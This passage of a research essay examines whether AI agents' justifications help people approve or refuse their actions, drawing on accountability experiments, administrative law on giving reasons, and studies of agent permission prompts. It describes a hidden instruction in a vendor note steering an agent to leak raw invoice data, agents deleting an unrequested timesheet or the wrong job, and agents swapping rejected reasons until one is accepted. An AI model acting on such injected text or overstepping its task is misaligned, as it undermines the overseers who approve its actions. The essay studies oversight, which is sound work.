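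The other results are harder to compare. Danry and colleagues measured belief on a five-point scale, while Wen and colleagues compared the same model before and after training rather than answers with and without reasons. The persuasion experiments measured the effect of whole conversations.

None of these experiments used an empty explanation as a control. Kim's study, for example, could have paired some answers with the sentence "This is the answer that the evidence supports." If a full paragraph had raised acceptance of wrong answers more than that sentence did, the model's ability to argue for wrong answers would pose a danger that the older research on empty reasons could not have revealed.

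## Approvers who must answer for their decisions

Most participants in the experiments so far answered only to the researchers. An approver at work may have to explain a decision to a manager or an auditor, and a reason can be useful for that explanation even if it doesn't convince the approver.

The psychologist Philip Tetlock developed an influential account of how accountability, the expectation of having to justify oneself to others, affects judgment. According to Psych Safety's *Accountability*, it assumes that people everywhere have to account for their conduct, and that they generally want to keep the approval of those they answer to. How they go about this depends on what they know and whether they have already taken a position:

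- People who know the audience's view and haven't committed themselves adopt that view. Tetlock calls this the acceptability heuristic. It amounts to choosing the option that will be easiest to defend.
- People who don't know the audience's view and haven't committed themselves try to think of objections in advance.
- People who have already committed themselves look for reasons why they were right.

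An approver whose boss wants disk space freed will lean towards approving deletions, while one who doesn't know what the boss wants will look for what could go wrong. An approver who agreed to a deletion yesterday will defend that decision.

### Before and after the decision

In a 1983 study, Tetlock gave people evidence from a murder trial in different orders. People tend to give too much weight to what they read first. Participants who knew while reading that they would have to justify their judgment did not show this bias, but those who found out only after reading did. Accountability apparently changed how people took in the evidence, so it did not help those who had already read it.

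Another of his 1983 studies compared audiences with known and unknown views. Tetlock, Skitka and Boettger (1989) later tested the whole account in a larger experiment, *Social and Cognitive Strategies for Coping With Accountability*, which asked 325 people about four political issues, including capital punishment and a freeze on nuclear weapons. Some believed their answers were confidential. Others expected to justify their opinions to another participant, whom the researchers described as liberal, described as conservative or did not describe. Half wrote down their thoughts before stating their position, and half afterwards.

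Coders scored the thoughts for complexity from 1 to 7. Someone who considered only the immorality of killing scored 1, and someone who also considered another side of the question scored about 3. The attitude scale also ran from 1 to 7, with higher scores indicating more liberal views.

| Had to answer to | Complexity, thoughts first | Complexity, position first | Attitude, thoughts first | Attitude, position first |
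| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nobody | 1.56 | 1.64 | 4.80 | 4.64 |
| Someone of unknown views | 2.05 | 1.39 | 4.68 | 4.50 |
| A liberal | 1.66 | 1.32 | 5.49 | 4.71 |
| A conservative | 1.76 | 1.47 | 4.37 | 4.67 |

The first and third columns of figures fit the predictions. People who thought first wrote the most complex thoughts when they didn't know the audience's views, and shifted their own views towards the audience's when they knew them. Among people who stated a position first, accountability made the thoughts they wrote afterwards simpler.

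These differences are small, at half a point or less for complexity, and a complex view isn't necessarily correct. In the experiment, people who had to state a position straight away did not move towards the audience. Tetlock and colleagues infer that the shift took some effort, because people had to imagine how the other person saw the issue, so "heuristic", which suggests a shortcut, may be the wrong word for it. If they are right, a justification written by an AI agent may save the approver that effort by supplying in advance what an auditor would want to hear.

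Accountability is pre-decisional when people learn before a decision that they must answer for it, and post-decisional when they learn this afterwards. But in this experiment, even those who stated their position first had known beforehand that they would have to justify it. Warning approvers in advance may therefore not be enough if they click "approve" before thinking about the request. Making people decide before they see an AI's advice, as Buçinca and colleagues did, may also cause a problem, because an accountable person might then defend that first answer against good advice as well as bad.

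### When accountability improves judgment

Lerner and Tetlock (1999), in *Accounting for the effects of accountability*, reviewed the research and concluded that accountability prompts self-critical thinking only under fairly specific conditions. Before forming an opinion, people should learn that they will have to justify it to an audience whose views they don't know. The audience should care about accuracy, be more interested in how people decided than in a particular outcome, be reasonably well informed, and have a legitimate reason to ask. Tetlock told the journalist Julie Beck (2017) that accountability nearly always influences decisions, but not always for the better.

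If an auditor works through a published checklist, approvers can know in advance what the auditor will look for, so the condition about unknown views isn't met. An auditor who can't tell a valid invoice from a forged one isn't well informed.

The review also found that accountability doesn't help when an error comes purely from not knowing a formal rule of decision-making. It probably doesn't help when the approver lacks facts either, such as those the office administrator needed about revision C.

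Accountability can also make judgment worse. Tetlock and Boettger (1989), in *Accountability*, asked people to make predictions from useful information, sometimes mixed with irrelevant details. Such details tend to make predictions less extreme, and they did so more among people who expected to justify their predictions. An accountable approver who reads everything might likewise give less weight to a warning sign, such as a supplier's new bank account, if it comes among several harmless facts about the supplier.

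Later reviews are similarly cautious. Hall (2015) notes that researchers have linked accountability to flawed performance evaluations and wasted resources. A National Academies chapter on intelligence analysis calls accountability "no panacea" and recommends testing any new form of it in controlled field trials.

### Answering for the process or the outcome

An organisation can hold people accountable for how they reached a decision (process accountability) or for how it turned out (outcome accountability). In a 1996 study by Siegel-Jacobs and Yates, people who expected to explain their procedure made better judgments in some respects, while those who expected to answer for their results did not.

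One likely reason is that a demand for good results doesn't tell anyone how to get them. Results also depend partly on luck, so a loan officer judged only on defaults will sometimes get blamed for a good decision and credited for a careless one.

Answering for the process has drawbacks too. *Process Versus Outcome Accountability* reviews the experiments that support process accountability but points out things they overlook. An obvious risk is that people will keep following a procedure, or appear to, after it has stopped serving its purpose.

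### Choosing what is easy to justify

Simonson (1989), in *Choice Based on Reasons*, tested whether people who expect to justify a choice pick an option because it is easy to argue for. He asked 372 students to choose between products, such as a six-pack of beer for $1.90 with a quality rating of 65 and one for $2.80 with a rating of 75. Some students also saw a third beer that was clearly worse than one of these two, such as one that cost $3.10 but had the same rating as the $2.80 beer.

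The third beer gives a student an argument for the $2.80 beer, which is better than the third beer, but no information about whether the extra quality is worth 90 cents. The argument resembles a placebic reason because it is obvious from the prices and ratings and doesn't bear on the difficult part of the choice.

Among students who believed their choices were confidential, 67% chose the $2.80 beer when the third beer made it look good, and 57% chose it when the third beer favoured its rival. Among those who expected the class to evaluate their choices, the figures were 87% and 53%. Across the two beers and two cars in the experiment, expecting evaluation increased the effect of the third option by about 17 percentage points on average. But it barely changed the share choosing the cheaper beer when the third beer favoured it, which was 44% among students expecting evaluation and 42% among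 the others. Students expecting evaluation may have thought that their classmates would approve of better beer.

Simonson also expected accountable people to favour compromises. They did in a pilot study with 147 students, but the effect was not detectable in the main study. When he asked 100 other students how the class would react, they thought the class would be less likely to criticise a compromise, but they didn't think a compromise would be easier to justify. Avoiding criticism and having a good argument are therefore different goals, and an approver may care more about the first.

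A later experiment supports Simonson less clearly. Connolly, Reb and Kausel (2013), in *Regret salience and accountability in the decoy effect*, asked 242 business students to choose a job for themselves or a manager for a company. The choices again included a third, inferior option meant to make one of the other two look better. Without further instructions, 68% chose the option it was meant to help, compared with 76% of those who expected to explain their choice. Chance could easily produce a difference of this size (rough 95% interval −6 to 22 points).

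A third group read a warning that they might later regret their choice, and only 41% of them chose the favoured option. Connolly and colleagues suggest that a weak argument can seem good enough for other people but not for oneself. In written accounts, 38% of the accountable group mentioned that the favoured option beat the inferior one, compared with 14% of the group warned about regret. But participants wrote these accounts after choosing, so the argument may have been a rationalization.

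If the finding extends to approvals, asking approvers "How would you feel if this deletion turned out to be wrong?" might help more than telling them "You will have to explain your decision." But the experiments used choices about job candidates and beers that had no right answer, so they can't show whether either prompt helps people reject wrong proposals.

*Do the Right Thing* describes a simulated meeting with staff from several advertising agencies. Accountability could lead them to emphasise what was acceptable to the people they felt they answered to, rather than the most accurate information.

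### Accountability with automated advice

Research on automation is more encouraging. It distinguishes omission errors, in which people miss a problem because the system did not report it, from commission errors, in which they follow a wrong instruction without checking it or despite evidence against it. Commission errors are a form of overreliance.

In *Automation*, Skitka reports an experiment in which 80 students did a simplified flying task, half of them with an automated aid. The aid gave six wrong instructions. The students using it followed an average of 3.92 of these, and nearly a quarter followed all six. The researchers had told them that the aid could be wrong and that the other instruments were always right, so they could have caught each error by checking a gauge.

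This experiment didn't vary accountability. In *The ameliorating effects of accountability on automation bias* (1996), Burdick, Skitka and colleagues tested accountability as a remedy with two groups of people. In 2000, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick reported that both kinds of error fell when people had to answer for their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions.

*Does Accountability and an Automation Decision Aid's Reliability Affect Human Performance* describes a smaller study in which 52 undergraduates identified targets in a simulated combat task with an automated aid. Those whose aid was right 60% of the time made more errors than those whose aid was right 80% of the time, but this difference disappeared among accountable participants. In *Accountability Increases Resource Sharing*, León, Chiou and Wilkins asked 40 people to manage resources alongside an AI agent. Those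 who expected to justify their strategy shared more with it, though sharing resources with an agent differs from judging its advice.

Skitka's students could easily check the aid against accurate instruments, so holding them accountable could encourage them to do so. Her aid also told people what to do without giving reasons. An accountable person who wrongly followed it would have had little justification to offer beyond the instruction itself.

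### A ready-made defence

When an AI agent writes a justification for each proposal, an approver who accepts can cite it if anyone asks, while one who refuses has to come up with their own reason. The justification therefore makes approval safer for the approver, whether or not it makes approval safer for the organisation. The more approvers worry about having to explain themselves, the more they value this protection, so accountability could raise acceptance of proposals that are well argued but wrong.

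The approver needn't believe the justification or learn anything from it, since its purpose is to satisfy someone else, such as an auditor. Even a placebic reason like "in line with the approved procedure" can do this if the auditor is willing to accept it.

*AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop*, an article in Tech Policy Press, argues that in workplaces where time is short and managers reward output, people may defer to an explanation that takes too long to verify, and that doing so can be rational.

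Accountability could also make approvers reject more proposals, both right and wrong, if nobody questions refusals, because refusing is then the safest choice. In signal-detection terms, the criterion (c) moves towards whichever answer is easier to defend.

One objection is that auditors can look beyond the stated reason and ask what the approver checked, and then a copied justification is no defence. The findings on process accountability support this objection, as do the automation experiments, in which people had something to check and were accountable for getting it right.

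But auditors can misjudge approvers. *Judging One's Own or Another Person's Responsibility in Interaction* (2022) concludes that when a system is far more capable than its user, outside observers such as managers may hold the user responsible for a bad result even though the user was right to trust the system. Users may also intervene more than they should, which worsens the overall results. An auditor who treats every unchecked approval as negligence could encourage pointless checks. Once approvers learn which checks the auditor looks for, they can do those and neglect others.

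An experimenter could test the argument directly by giving people right and wrong proposals, with and without a written justification, and telling half of them that they will have to explain their decisions. If the ready-made defence matters, the justification should raise acceptance of wrong proposals more among the accountable half. The argument is mistaken, at least for that task, if accountability reduces acceptance of wrong proposals equally with and without the justification. The experiments on beer and autopilots each cover only part of this design, so the argument is plausible but still unproven.

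### The manager and the auditor

A manager approves payments that an AI agent proposes. One request is for £48,000 to a regular supplier, with the reason "Invoice matches the purchase order and delivery note. Bank details updated at the supplier's request." A fraudster sent the new bank details, which the manager could discover with a 15-minute call to the supplier.

The approver believes that 2% of such payment requests are wrong. If a payment goes to the wrong account, the company will notice and the auditor will open the record. Being blamed would be as bad for her as 40 hours of work.

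The cost-benefit account of checking applies here with one change, which is that her loss depends on whether anyone blames her. If b is the chance of blame after a wrong payment, the expected loss from not phoning is:

0.02 × b × 2,400 minutes = 48b minutes

With no stated reason in the record, she is certain she would be blamed, so b is 1. Her expected loss is 48 minutes, and she makes the phone call. Now suppose the record contains the agent's reason, and she expects the auditor to read only that. The reason sounds careful, so she puts the chance of blame at one in ten. Her expected loss falls to about five minutes, and she approves without phoning.

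If a call exposes every fraud, the stated reason has raised her acceptance of wrong payments from none to all. She still thinks that 2% are wrong, so an experimenter who asked her privately how likely the payment was to be right would find no sign that the reason had persuaded her. The experimenter can use her answer to distinguish a need for something defensible from the effects of polish or strong arguments, which should make her more confident.

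The auditor can make the call worthwhile again by asking the approver whom she phoned and checking her answer against the company's phone records. She doesn't have to be certain of being caught if she skips the call, because making it is worthwhile as long as b is above 15/48, or about 31%. But if the auditor only looks for a ticked box marked "supplier confirmed", ticking it takes a second and protects her just as well as the agent's reason did.

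The auditor's choice of which payments to examine also matters. If 98% of payments are right whether or not the approver phones, an auditor who examines only the failures will almost never see that she skipped a call. The approver is then answering for outcomes, and a long run of good ones may persuade her that she can stop phoning. An auditor who also examines some of the payments that went well can find skipped calls before one of them lets a wrong payment through.

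## The legal duty to give reasons and the drift to standard wording

Public officials often have to give written reasons for a decision, which a judge may later review. Lawyers have argued for decades about what such reasons achieve, and officials have had time to learn which wording is likely to satisfy a court.

### Why officials must give reasons

One purpose of the duty is to make officials decide more carefully. An official who can't write a sentence in support of a refusal may realise that the refusal is a mistake. Reasons also allow a court to review a decision without making it afresh, and they show respect for the person affected. *Small Things like Reasons are Put in a Jar* (Mashaw, 2001) connects reasons with the legitimacy of government agencies. On this view, officials who use power without explaining it treat people as objects rather than as individuals who can reason.

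In his 1995 article *Giving Reasons*, the legal philosopher Frederick Schauer pointed out that a reason is usually more general than the decision it supports. If an official refuses an application because the applicant has lived in the area for only eight months, she implies that eight months is too short for other applicants too. If she then approves another applicant who has lived there just as long, she will have to explain why.

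This also gives officials a motive to be vague. "Length of residence" commits the official to almost nothing.

### The main rules

In a later article, Mashaw describes giving reasons as a common and important feature of both US and EU administrative law. The US Administrative Procedure Act requires agencies to publish a "concise general statement" of the basis and purpose of most new rules. An agency that denies someone's request must briefly state its grounds, unless it is affirming an earlier denial or the denial is self-explanatory. After a formal hearing, an agency must give findings and reasons on every material issue.

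Courts have made the duty to give reasons more demanding. In *Motor Vehicle Manufacturers Association v. State Farm* (1983), the US Supreme Court required a "rational connection between the facts found and the choice made". The government had repealed a rule requiring airbags or automatic seat belts in new cars without explaining why it didn't require airbags instead.

Article 296 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union requires EU institutions to give reasons for their legal acts. Article 41 of the EU Charter of Fundamental Rights makes this duty part of the right to good administration. The reasons must be clear enough for the EU's Court of Justice to assess whether a decision is lawful.

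English common law has no general duty to give reasons, but judges impose one where fairness requires it. In *Doody* (1993), the House of Lords held that the Home Secretary had to tell prisoners serving mandatory life sentences why he had set the minimum period they would spend in prison.

### Reasons that come too late

A US agency generally can't defend a decision in court with a better reason than the one it gave at the time. This rule comes from *Securities and Exchange Commission v. Chenery Corporation* (1943).

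The managers of a utility company bought 12,407 of its preferred shares while the Commission was considering plans to reorganise the company. The Commission approved a plan that converted other people's preferred shares into stock in the new company, but made the managers surrender theirs for what they had paid plus 4% interest. It had found no fraud or concealment, but said it was applying principles of fairness that courts had already established.

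The Supreme Court found that courts had established no such principle. The Commission also argued that its long experience with reorganisations justified treating managers strictly. That might have been a good reason, but the Commission had not relied on it when it made the order, so the Court would not uphold the order on that ground.

The Commission then reconsidered the case and, as the Supreme Court put it when the dispute returned in 1947, "recast its rationale, and reached the same result". This time the Court upheld the order, so the managers lost their shares even though they had forced the Commission to change its reason.

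*Chenery Unmasked* argues that the ban on later reasons is too absolute, because relying on them is sometimes sensible. For example, sending a case back wastes time if the agency is certain to reach the same result. But an agency that could add reasons after being sued would have less incentive to find good ones before it acted. Lawson and Postell (2024) criticise the 1947 decision but say they don't question the earlier rule.

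### How a reason becomes a formula

An officer who decides dozens of similar applications a day soon has a standard sentence for each common reason for refusal. This saves time and helps the officer treat similar people alike. Standard wording can also be informative, since "No credit file" may tell a rejected borrower something new even if many others have received the same words.

Because a decision can be reviewed, new wording is risky. A new paragraph can misstate the law or overlook a document, and the applicant's lawyer can challenge every phrase. The office's legal advisers will remove any phrase a judge objects to from future letters, while colleagues can copy the wording of a refusal that a judge upholds. The remaining sentences are those that survived appeals, which may not be the ones that best explain the decisions.

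An example with invented numbers illustrates why judicial criticism alone may not change how a busy office writes. Suppose an officer takes 20 minutes to write an original explanation and one minute to use a template. One refused applicant in 20 appeals, and each decision that a court overturns adds five hours of work for the officer. Even if courts overturned every appealed refusal that used the template and none that used original wording, the template would take an average of 16 minutes per refusal, compared with 20 for an original explanation.

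Standard wording can result in a placebic reason. If the law requires an officer to refuse a visa when not satisfied that the visitor will leave the country, an applicant who reads "I am not satisfied that you will leave" learns nothing more than that the visa was refused.

### Detention orders

Under the European Convention on Human Rights, judges need good grounds for keeping someone in jail before trial. In *Yağcı and Sargın v. Turkey* (1995), the European Court of Human Rights criticised orders extending the detention of two politicians because they nearly always used "an identical, not to say stereotyped, form of words". In *Becciev v. Moldova* (2005), it criticised judges who had paraphrased the grounds in the criminal procedure code without explaining how they applied to the man in custody.

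Repeated wording is a particular problem in these cases because the facts change. A fear that a suspect will pressure witnesses may be reasonable in the first week and baseless once they have testified. A later order that repeats the first week's wording doesn't show whether the judge considered this change. The judge may have thought hard about the case and then filled in the usual form.

### Canadian visa refusals

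Canadian officers can refuse a temporary visa if they aren't satisfied that the applicant will leave at the end of the stay. Refusal letters commonly cite grounds such as family ties, finances or the purpose of the visit.

Canada's immigration department built Chinook, a tool based on Microsoft Excel, to help officers process large numbers of applications. It displays many applications in a spreadsheet and can generate standard text for refusal notes. The department says officers still make the decisions, but a reader can't tell from the standard text how carefully an officer studied the file.

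In *Canada v. Vavilov* (2019), a case about the citizenship of a man born in Toronto to Russian spies, the Supreme Court of Canada set out how judges should review the reasons officials give for their decisions. Judges should begin with those reasons and ask whether they justify the decision. The reasons need not be perfect, but they should reflect how much is at stake for the person affected. The Court said that reasons are rarely helpful if they only repeat the statute, summarise the arguments and state a conclusion.

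Since then, Federal Court judges have accepted short reasons from busy visa officers but overturned refusals when the standard phrases did not address important evidence. An office could respond by studying files more carefully, or by adding a space for the applicant's bank balance to its template.

### Credit denials in the United States

The Equal Credit Opportunity Act and its implementing rules, Regulation B, require American lenders to give rejected applicants specific reasons for the decision. According to *The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons* (Barocas, Selbst and Raghavan, 2019), lenders in practice give no more than four reasons. The suggested wording on a sample form includes "income insufficient for amount of credit requested", "length of employment" and "unable to verify income".

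Congress wanted the notices to educate people. A rejected applicant would learn, for example, that a recent change of job had counted against her. But the official commentary on Regulation B says that lenders need not explain how or why a factor mattered. They may write "length of residence" instead of "too short a period of residence".

Regulation B also requires lenders to disclose the "actual reasons" for a denial, which is harder than it sounds when a score combines many factors. The commentary suggests two methods. A lender can look for the factors on which the applicant fell furthest below people who only just qualified, or furthest below all applicants. The two can give different answers. Suppose an applicant scores 70 points and needs 90:

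| | Income | Length of employment | Credit history |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| This applicant | 20 | 10 | 40 |
| Average of those who just qualified | 35 | 15 | 42 |
| Average of all applicants | 24 | 18 | 45 |

The applicant's biggest shortfall is in income when she is compared with people who just qualified, but in length of employment when she is compared with all applicants. Both reasons come from the same score and neither is a lie, so a lender has some freedom to choose which to give her. Barocas and colleagues point out that neither method is designed to find the change that would have reversed the decision, and that it isn't clear whether lenders use either.

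A statement such as "Had you earned $5,000 more, your request for credit would have been approved" is more precise but can still mislead. If the applicant takes a better-paid job, her length of employment falls to zero, and the lender may reject her again.

A machine learning model may use a very large number of factors, but the notice names only a few, so lenders have more reasons to choose from. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, the regulator, addressed this in two circulars. *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03* (2022) states that lenders still owe applicants specific reasons when their algorithms are too complex to interpret easily. Circular 2023-03 states that lenders must not pick the nearest item on the sample form if it doesn't accurately reflect the real reason.

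The bureau withdrew both circulars on 12 May 2025, and its *Withdrawn Guidance* page still listed them as withdrawn in June 2026. They were among 67 guidance documents it withdrew that day, according to the National Consumer Law Center (2025), which also explains how lawyers can still use them in court. The withdrawal removed the bureau's interpretation of the law but did not repeal the Act or the requirement in Regulation B to disclose the actual reasons.

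### A full explanation that was contrived

An explanation can be detailed and specific to the case without being the real one. In 2018 the US Secretary of Commerce, Wilbur Ross, decided to add a citizenship question to the 2020 census. He said the Department of Justice needed better data to enforce the Voting Rights Act, which protects minority voters.

Ross explained the decision at some length. Census Bureau staff wanted to rely on existing government records, which would have left them to estimate the citizenship of about 35 million people, compared with 13.8 million if the question were added. They also predicted that the question would lower the response rate of noncitizen households by 5.1%, and Ross explained why he found that prediction inconclusive.

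In *Department of Commerce v. New York* (2019), the Supreme Court called the decision to add a citizenship question to the 2020 census "reasonable and reasonably explained". It still sent the decision back to the department, because the stated reason, enforcing the Voting Rights Act, "seems to have been contrived".

Ross had started trying to add the question about a week after taking office, and nothing in the record suggested he was then thinking about voting rights. His policy director didn't know why he wanted the question but considered it his job to "find the best rationale". The director tried to get a request from the Department of Homeland Security and from an immigration office, neither of which enforces the Voting Rights Act. The Justice Department's civil rights staff expressed interest only after Ross had contacted the Attorney General himself, and their letter drew heavily on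 contributions from Ross's department.

The *Chenery* rule does not protect against this, because Ross gave his reason when he made the decision. Reading the explanation more carefully would not have exposed the problem either. The judges had more than 12,000 pages of internal material, as well as evidence from outside the official record. US courts normally allow that kind of inquiry into an official's thinking only after a strong showing of bad faith, and the majority said it should remain rare.

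Justice Clarence Thomas, joined by two colleagues, objected that the Court had never before overturned an agency's decision solely because it doubted the sincerity of an otherwise adequate reason. He warned that political opponents can easily accuse officials of hidden motives, and that courts could face endless disputes about them. He thought the evidence proved at most that officials had unstated reasons as well as stated ones, which the majority agreed is often the case.

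His position is more persuasive when people can check the stated reason for themselves, as they could with the path through the maze. They couldn't do that with the census decision. The majority said the decision required weighing uncertain risks and competing values, and that the evidence supported more than one reasonable choice. The public therefore had to rely on Ross's judgment that better voting-rights data was worth the risk of fewer responses. If he hadn't actually weighed the two, his explanation was poor evidence that the data was worth that risk.

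The ruling left Ross free to try again with another reason, as the Commission had done in *Chenery*. The administration dropped the question the following month, which the Congressional Research Service (2019) thought would probably end the remaining lawsuits.

### Whether giving reasons improves decisions

The duty to give reasons is old and widespread, but there is little direct evidence about whether it works. Scholars have long disagreed on the question, yet Stiglitz, in *Bureaucratic Reasoning*, calls official reason-giving "surprisingly unexamined empirically".

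Cases that judges send back to agencies offer some indirect evidence. Peter Schuck and Donald Elliott studied US agencies' responses in 1990 and found that challengers won major changes in a large minority of cases, so agencies don't always do what the Commission did in *Chenery*. But these agencies had also been sued and had to reconsider the decision, either of which might have changed their minds without any duty to write reasons.

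The experiments in which accountability improved judgment have a similar limitation, because participants had an audience as well as an explanation to prepare.

People who receive reasons may not put much pressure on officials to improve them. Binns, Van Kleek and colleagues (2018), in *'It's Reducing a Human Being to a Percentage'*, asked people about fictional automated decisions, including refused loans and promotions. Explanation style mainly affected how just a decision seemed when participants saw several styles. When they saw only one, differences between the cases obscured any effect. Someone refused a loan normally receives one letter, so they have nothing to compare it with.

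A direct test would give officials a set of files with known right answers. Some officials would write a reason before deciding, some would choose one from a list afterwards, and some would record only yes or no. If writing a reason disciplines judgment, the first group should be best at telling applications they should grant from those they should refuse. If all three groups do equally well, the duty to give reasons may still help courts and applicants, but the claim that it disciplines judgment would be much weaker.

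### Where AI agents differ from officials

*Reasoned A(I)dministration* (2022) examines whether the duty to give reasons can work meaningfully when EU bodies rely on AI. An AI agent that needs a person's approval raises a slightly different problem, because it gives its reasons to the approver before it acts.

The pressures that produce templates apply to AI agents too. An agent can send more requests in a day than a visa officer decides in a month. If developers train it on approvals, the training favours wording that has won approval before, much as an office keeps the sentences that survived appeals.

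But the formulas may be harder to spot when a language model writes them. Judges in Strasbourg could see that the detention orders were stereotyped because the wording hardly changed. A language model can easily phrase the same empty reason in many ways, so varied wording is no longer a sign that someone considered each case.

The biggest difference is that the person affected by an agent's action may never see the reason for it. A refused visa applicant knows her own finances and has a strong motive to object if the letter gets them wrong. Article 41 of the EU Charter also gives people a right to be heard before an official takes a measure that would harm them. When an agent asks an office administrator for permission to delete test records, the engineers who need those records may not know about the request in time to object, and a later appeal won't restore the only copy. The argument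 from respect also has little force here, because the agent gives its reason to the administrator rather than to the engineers.

An agent can also replace a rejected reason much faster than a government department can. Four years passed between the two *Chenery* rulings, while an agent can give a new reason in seconds. If it can keep trying, the approver may end up choosing the most persuasive reason for an action that should never have gone ahead.

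## Requiring an AI agent to justify an action before a person approves it

An AI agent can ask a person to approve its whole plan before it starts, or to approve a single action before taking it. Magentic-UI, a Microsoft research agent that operates a web browser, does both. Users can edit its plan, and it asks again before taking an action it can't undo. According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), OpenAI's Operator asks for confirmation before actions with real-world consequences, requires the user to watch while it works on sensitive sites such as email, and declines some risky tasks. Amazon's Bedrock Agents can ask for a yes or no, or hand an action back so the user can change its details.

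Many agents give reasons for their actions. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) lists descriptions of an agent's actions and the reasons for them among the things current systems display. A designer could also require a reason, so that an agent can't request permission to delete a folder without giving one.

Approval prompts are only one way people supervise agents. The 17 experienced developers interviewed for *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (Dhanorkar and Passi, 2026) also set limits in advance, planned work with the agent, watched it run and reviewed the results. Requiring the agent to give a reason would matter most when the prompt is the last chance to stop an irreversible action.

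### What a high approval rate shows

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users of Claude Code, the company's programming agent, accept 93% of its permission prompts. A later Anthropic announcement, *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), puts the figure at 97% and suggests that many users approve by reflex.

The rate alone doesn't establish that. Call a proposal good if a fully informed approver would allow it, and let g be the share of proposals that are good. Then:

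approval rate = gH + (1 − g)F

If 97% of the prompts were good, users could have approved 97% of them without making a mistake. If only 90% were good, a 97% approval rate would mean that users approved at least 70% of the bad ones. Anthropic acknowledges that most prompts are probably for safe, routine commands.

The company also reports that users reject 39% of the plans Claude Code shows them, which suggests that they read plans more closely than single commands. The rejections don't necessarily mean that users are catching errors, since people can reject a sound plan because they want a different approach.

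What people do to avoid prompts is better evidence of fatigue. About 62% of Claude Code users have switched off permission checks or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, which can do almost anything on a computer. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) found that in 80 of 290 incident reports, the user had let the agent act without asking. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, warns that repeated approval may reflect habit, fatigue or a need to keep work moving rather than growing trust. People who give up prompts can still supervise the agent, though. Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code* reports that experienced users approve more actions automatically but also interrupt the agent more often.

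*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) cites security research that predates AI agents. In studies from 2010 and 2012, people accepted consent dialogs that looked like familiar boilerplate, and few read or understood the permission screens shown when they installed an app. A 2013 study found that a warning's effect depends strongly on its design, so better design may partly prevent people from getting used to warnings and ignoring them.

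### Experiments with bad proposals

Researchers can measure how often people approve bad proposals only if they know which proposals are bad. Anthropic hired 1,053 paid testers for a coding study and replaced one permission prompt in each session with a clearly dangerous command. 143 testers refused it, and the other 86% approved it. Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session but about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

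Anthropic was testing its own product, an automated reviewer that blocked 89% of the same commands. It has since made the reviewer the default for many users. The testers worked in a test environment and had no files of their own to lose. The drop over time is consistent with habituation, but the testers who got through 50 prompts may have been the fastest and least careful.

*Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025) studied approval of whole plans. In the study, 248 people supervised an agent built on GPT-3.5, an older language model, in six simulated tasks such as booking a flight or paying a credit card bill. Three of the agent's plans were correct and three had flaws. Among participants who couldn't edit the plans, an average of 87% trusted the correct plans to produce the right result, and 87% trusted the flawed ones.

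Some of that trust was reasonable, even though participants appeared unable to tell good plans from bad at all. When the agent ran the plans without help, the flawed plan for the credit card task produced the right result 78% of the time, while the correct plan for a trip to Japan did so only 6% of the time. Other participants could edit the plans, and their edits often made them worse. On a five-point scale, the average quality of each of the three correct plans fell from 5 to between 4.3 and 4.8.

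In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) tested a case closer to the agent on the shared drive. In one condition, 34 people without software backgrounds approved or refused each of 18 actions in a simulated day. The prompts described each action in plain language without recommending it. Eleven were necessary for the tasks the user had set, and seven went beyond them. People approved 94% of the necessary actions and 40% of the others. Twelve of the 34 let the agent permanently delete an old work timesheet that nobody had asked it to delete.

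However, going beyond the task isn't always bad. Thirty of the 34 let the agent phone the airport to confirm a flight, and many may have been glad of the help.

Hossain and colleagues examined a harder case, in which each step looks harmless. A user asks an agent to send an auditor summary totals only. Hidden instructions in a vendor's note lead the agent to copy raw invoice rows into a file, and it then asks to send that file to the auditor. The user has already approved both the recipient and the tool, so the approval request looks fine.

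Researchers assigned each of 80 volunteers to one of four kinds of prompt. The first gave a short description of the action, and the second added its exact details. The third also included the user's original instructions and a log of everything the agent had done. The fourth contained the same facts as the log, but with a sentence connecting them, such as "The attachment was built from raw invoice rows." Each person judged 12 proposals, half of which were bad.

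| Study and prompt | Good approved (H) | Bad approved (F) | d′ | c |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| He and colleagues, plans (stated trust) | 87% | 87% | 0.0 | −1.1 |
| Yan, plain description | 94% | 40% | 1.8 | −0.7 |
| Hossain and colleagues, short description | 92% | 55% | 1.3 | −0.8 |
| Same, exact details | 90% | 43% | 1.4 | −0.6 |
| Same, instructions and log | 88% | 33% | 1.6 | −0.3 |
| Same, facts connected | 86% | 24% | 1.8 | −0.2 |

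As the prompts became more informative, people got better at telling good proposals from bad ones (d′) and less willing to approve any proposal (c). The differences between neighbouring rows are uncertain because each prompt had only 20 people. Connecting the facts reduced bad approvals by an estimated 7.9 points compared with the log, but the 95% interval runs from a reduction of 19.7 points to an increase of 3.8.

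None of these experiments compared approval prompts with and without the agent's own reason. They show how people approve actions now, so any argument for requiring a reason must rely partly on other evidence.

### The argument for a compulsory reason

Someone who wants agents to justify every action could argue as follows:

- The reason tells the approver something he doesn't know.
- He uses it to tell good proposals from bad ones.
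- The benefit outweighs the harm from any extra bad proposals he approves.
- Having to write a reason improves the agent's proposals.

The last claim could justify the requirement by itself, because better proposals help even an approver who reads nothing.

Approvers lack information. In 31 of the 290 incident reports, the prompt showed a command instead of what the command would do to the user's files. A request to run a script called "setup.py" looks routine, but approving it allows whatever the script contains. The approver needs a description of what the script will do, which is different from a reason for running it.

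A reason can help when it reveals a mistaken assumption. In one incident Anthropic describes, a user told an agent to "cancel my job", and the agent picked the job with the most similar name and tried to delete it. The user might well have approved an approval prompt that only named the job. If the agent had added "I chose this job because its name is the closest match", the user would have known what to check. Similarly, if an agent mistakes a shared database for a test copy, stating that assumption lets the user check it.

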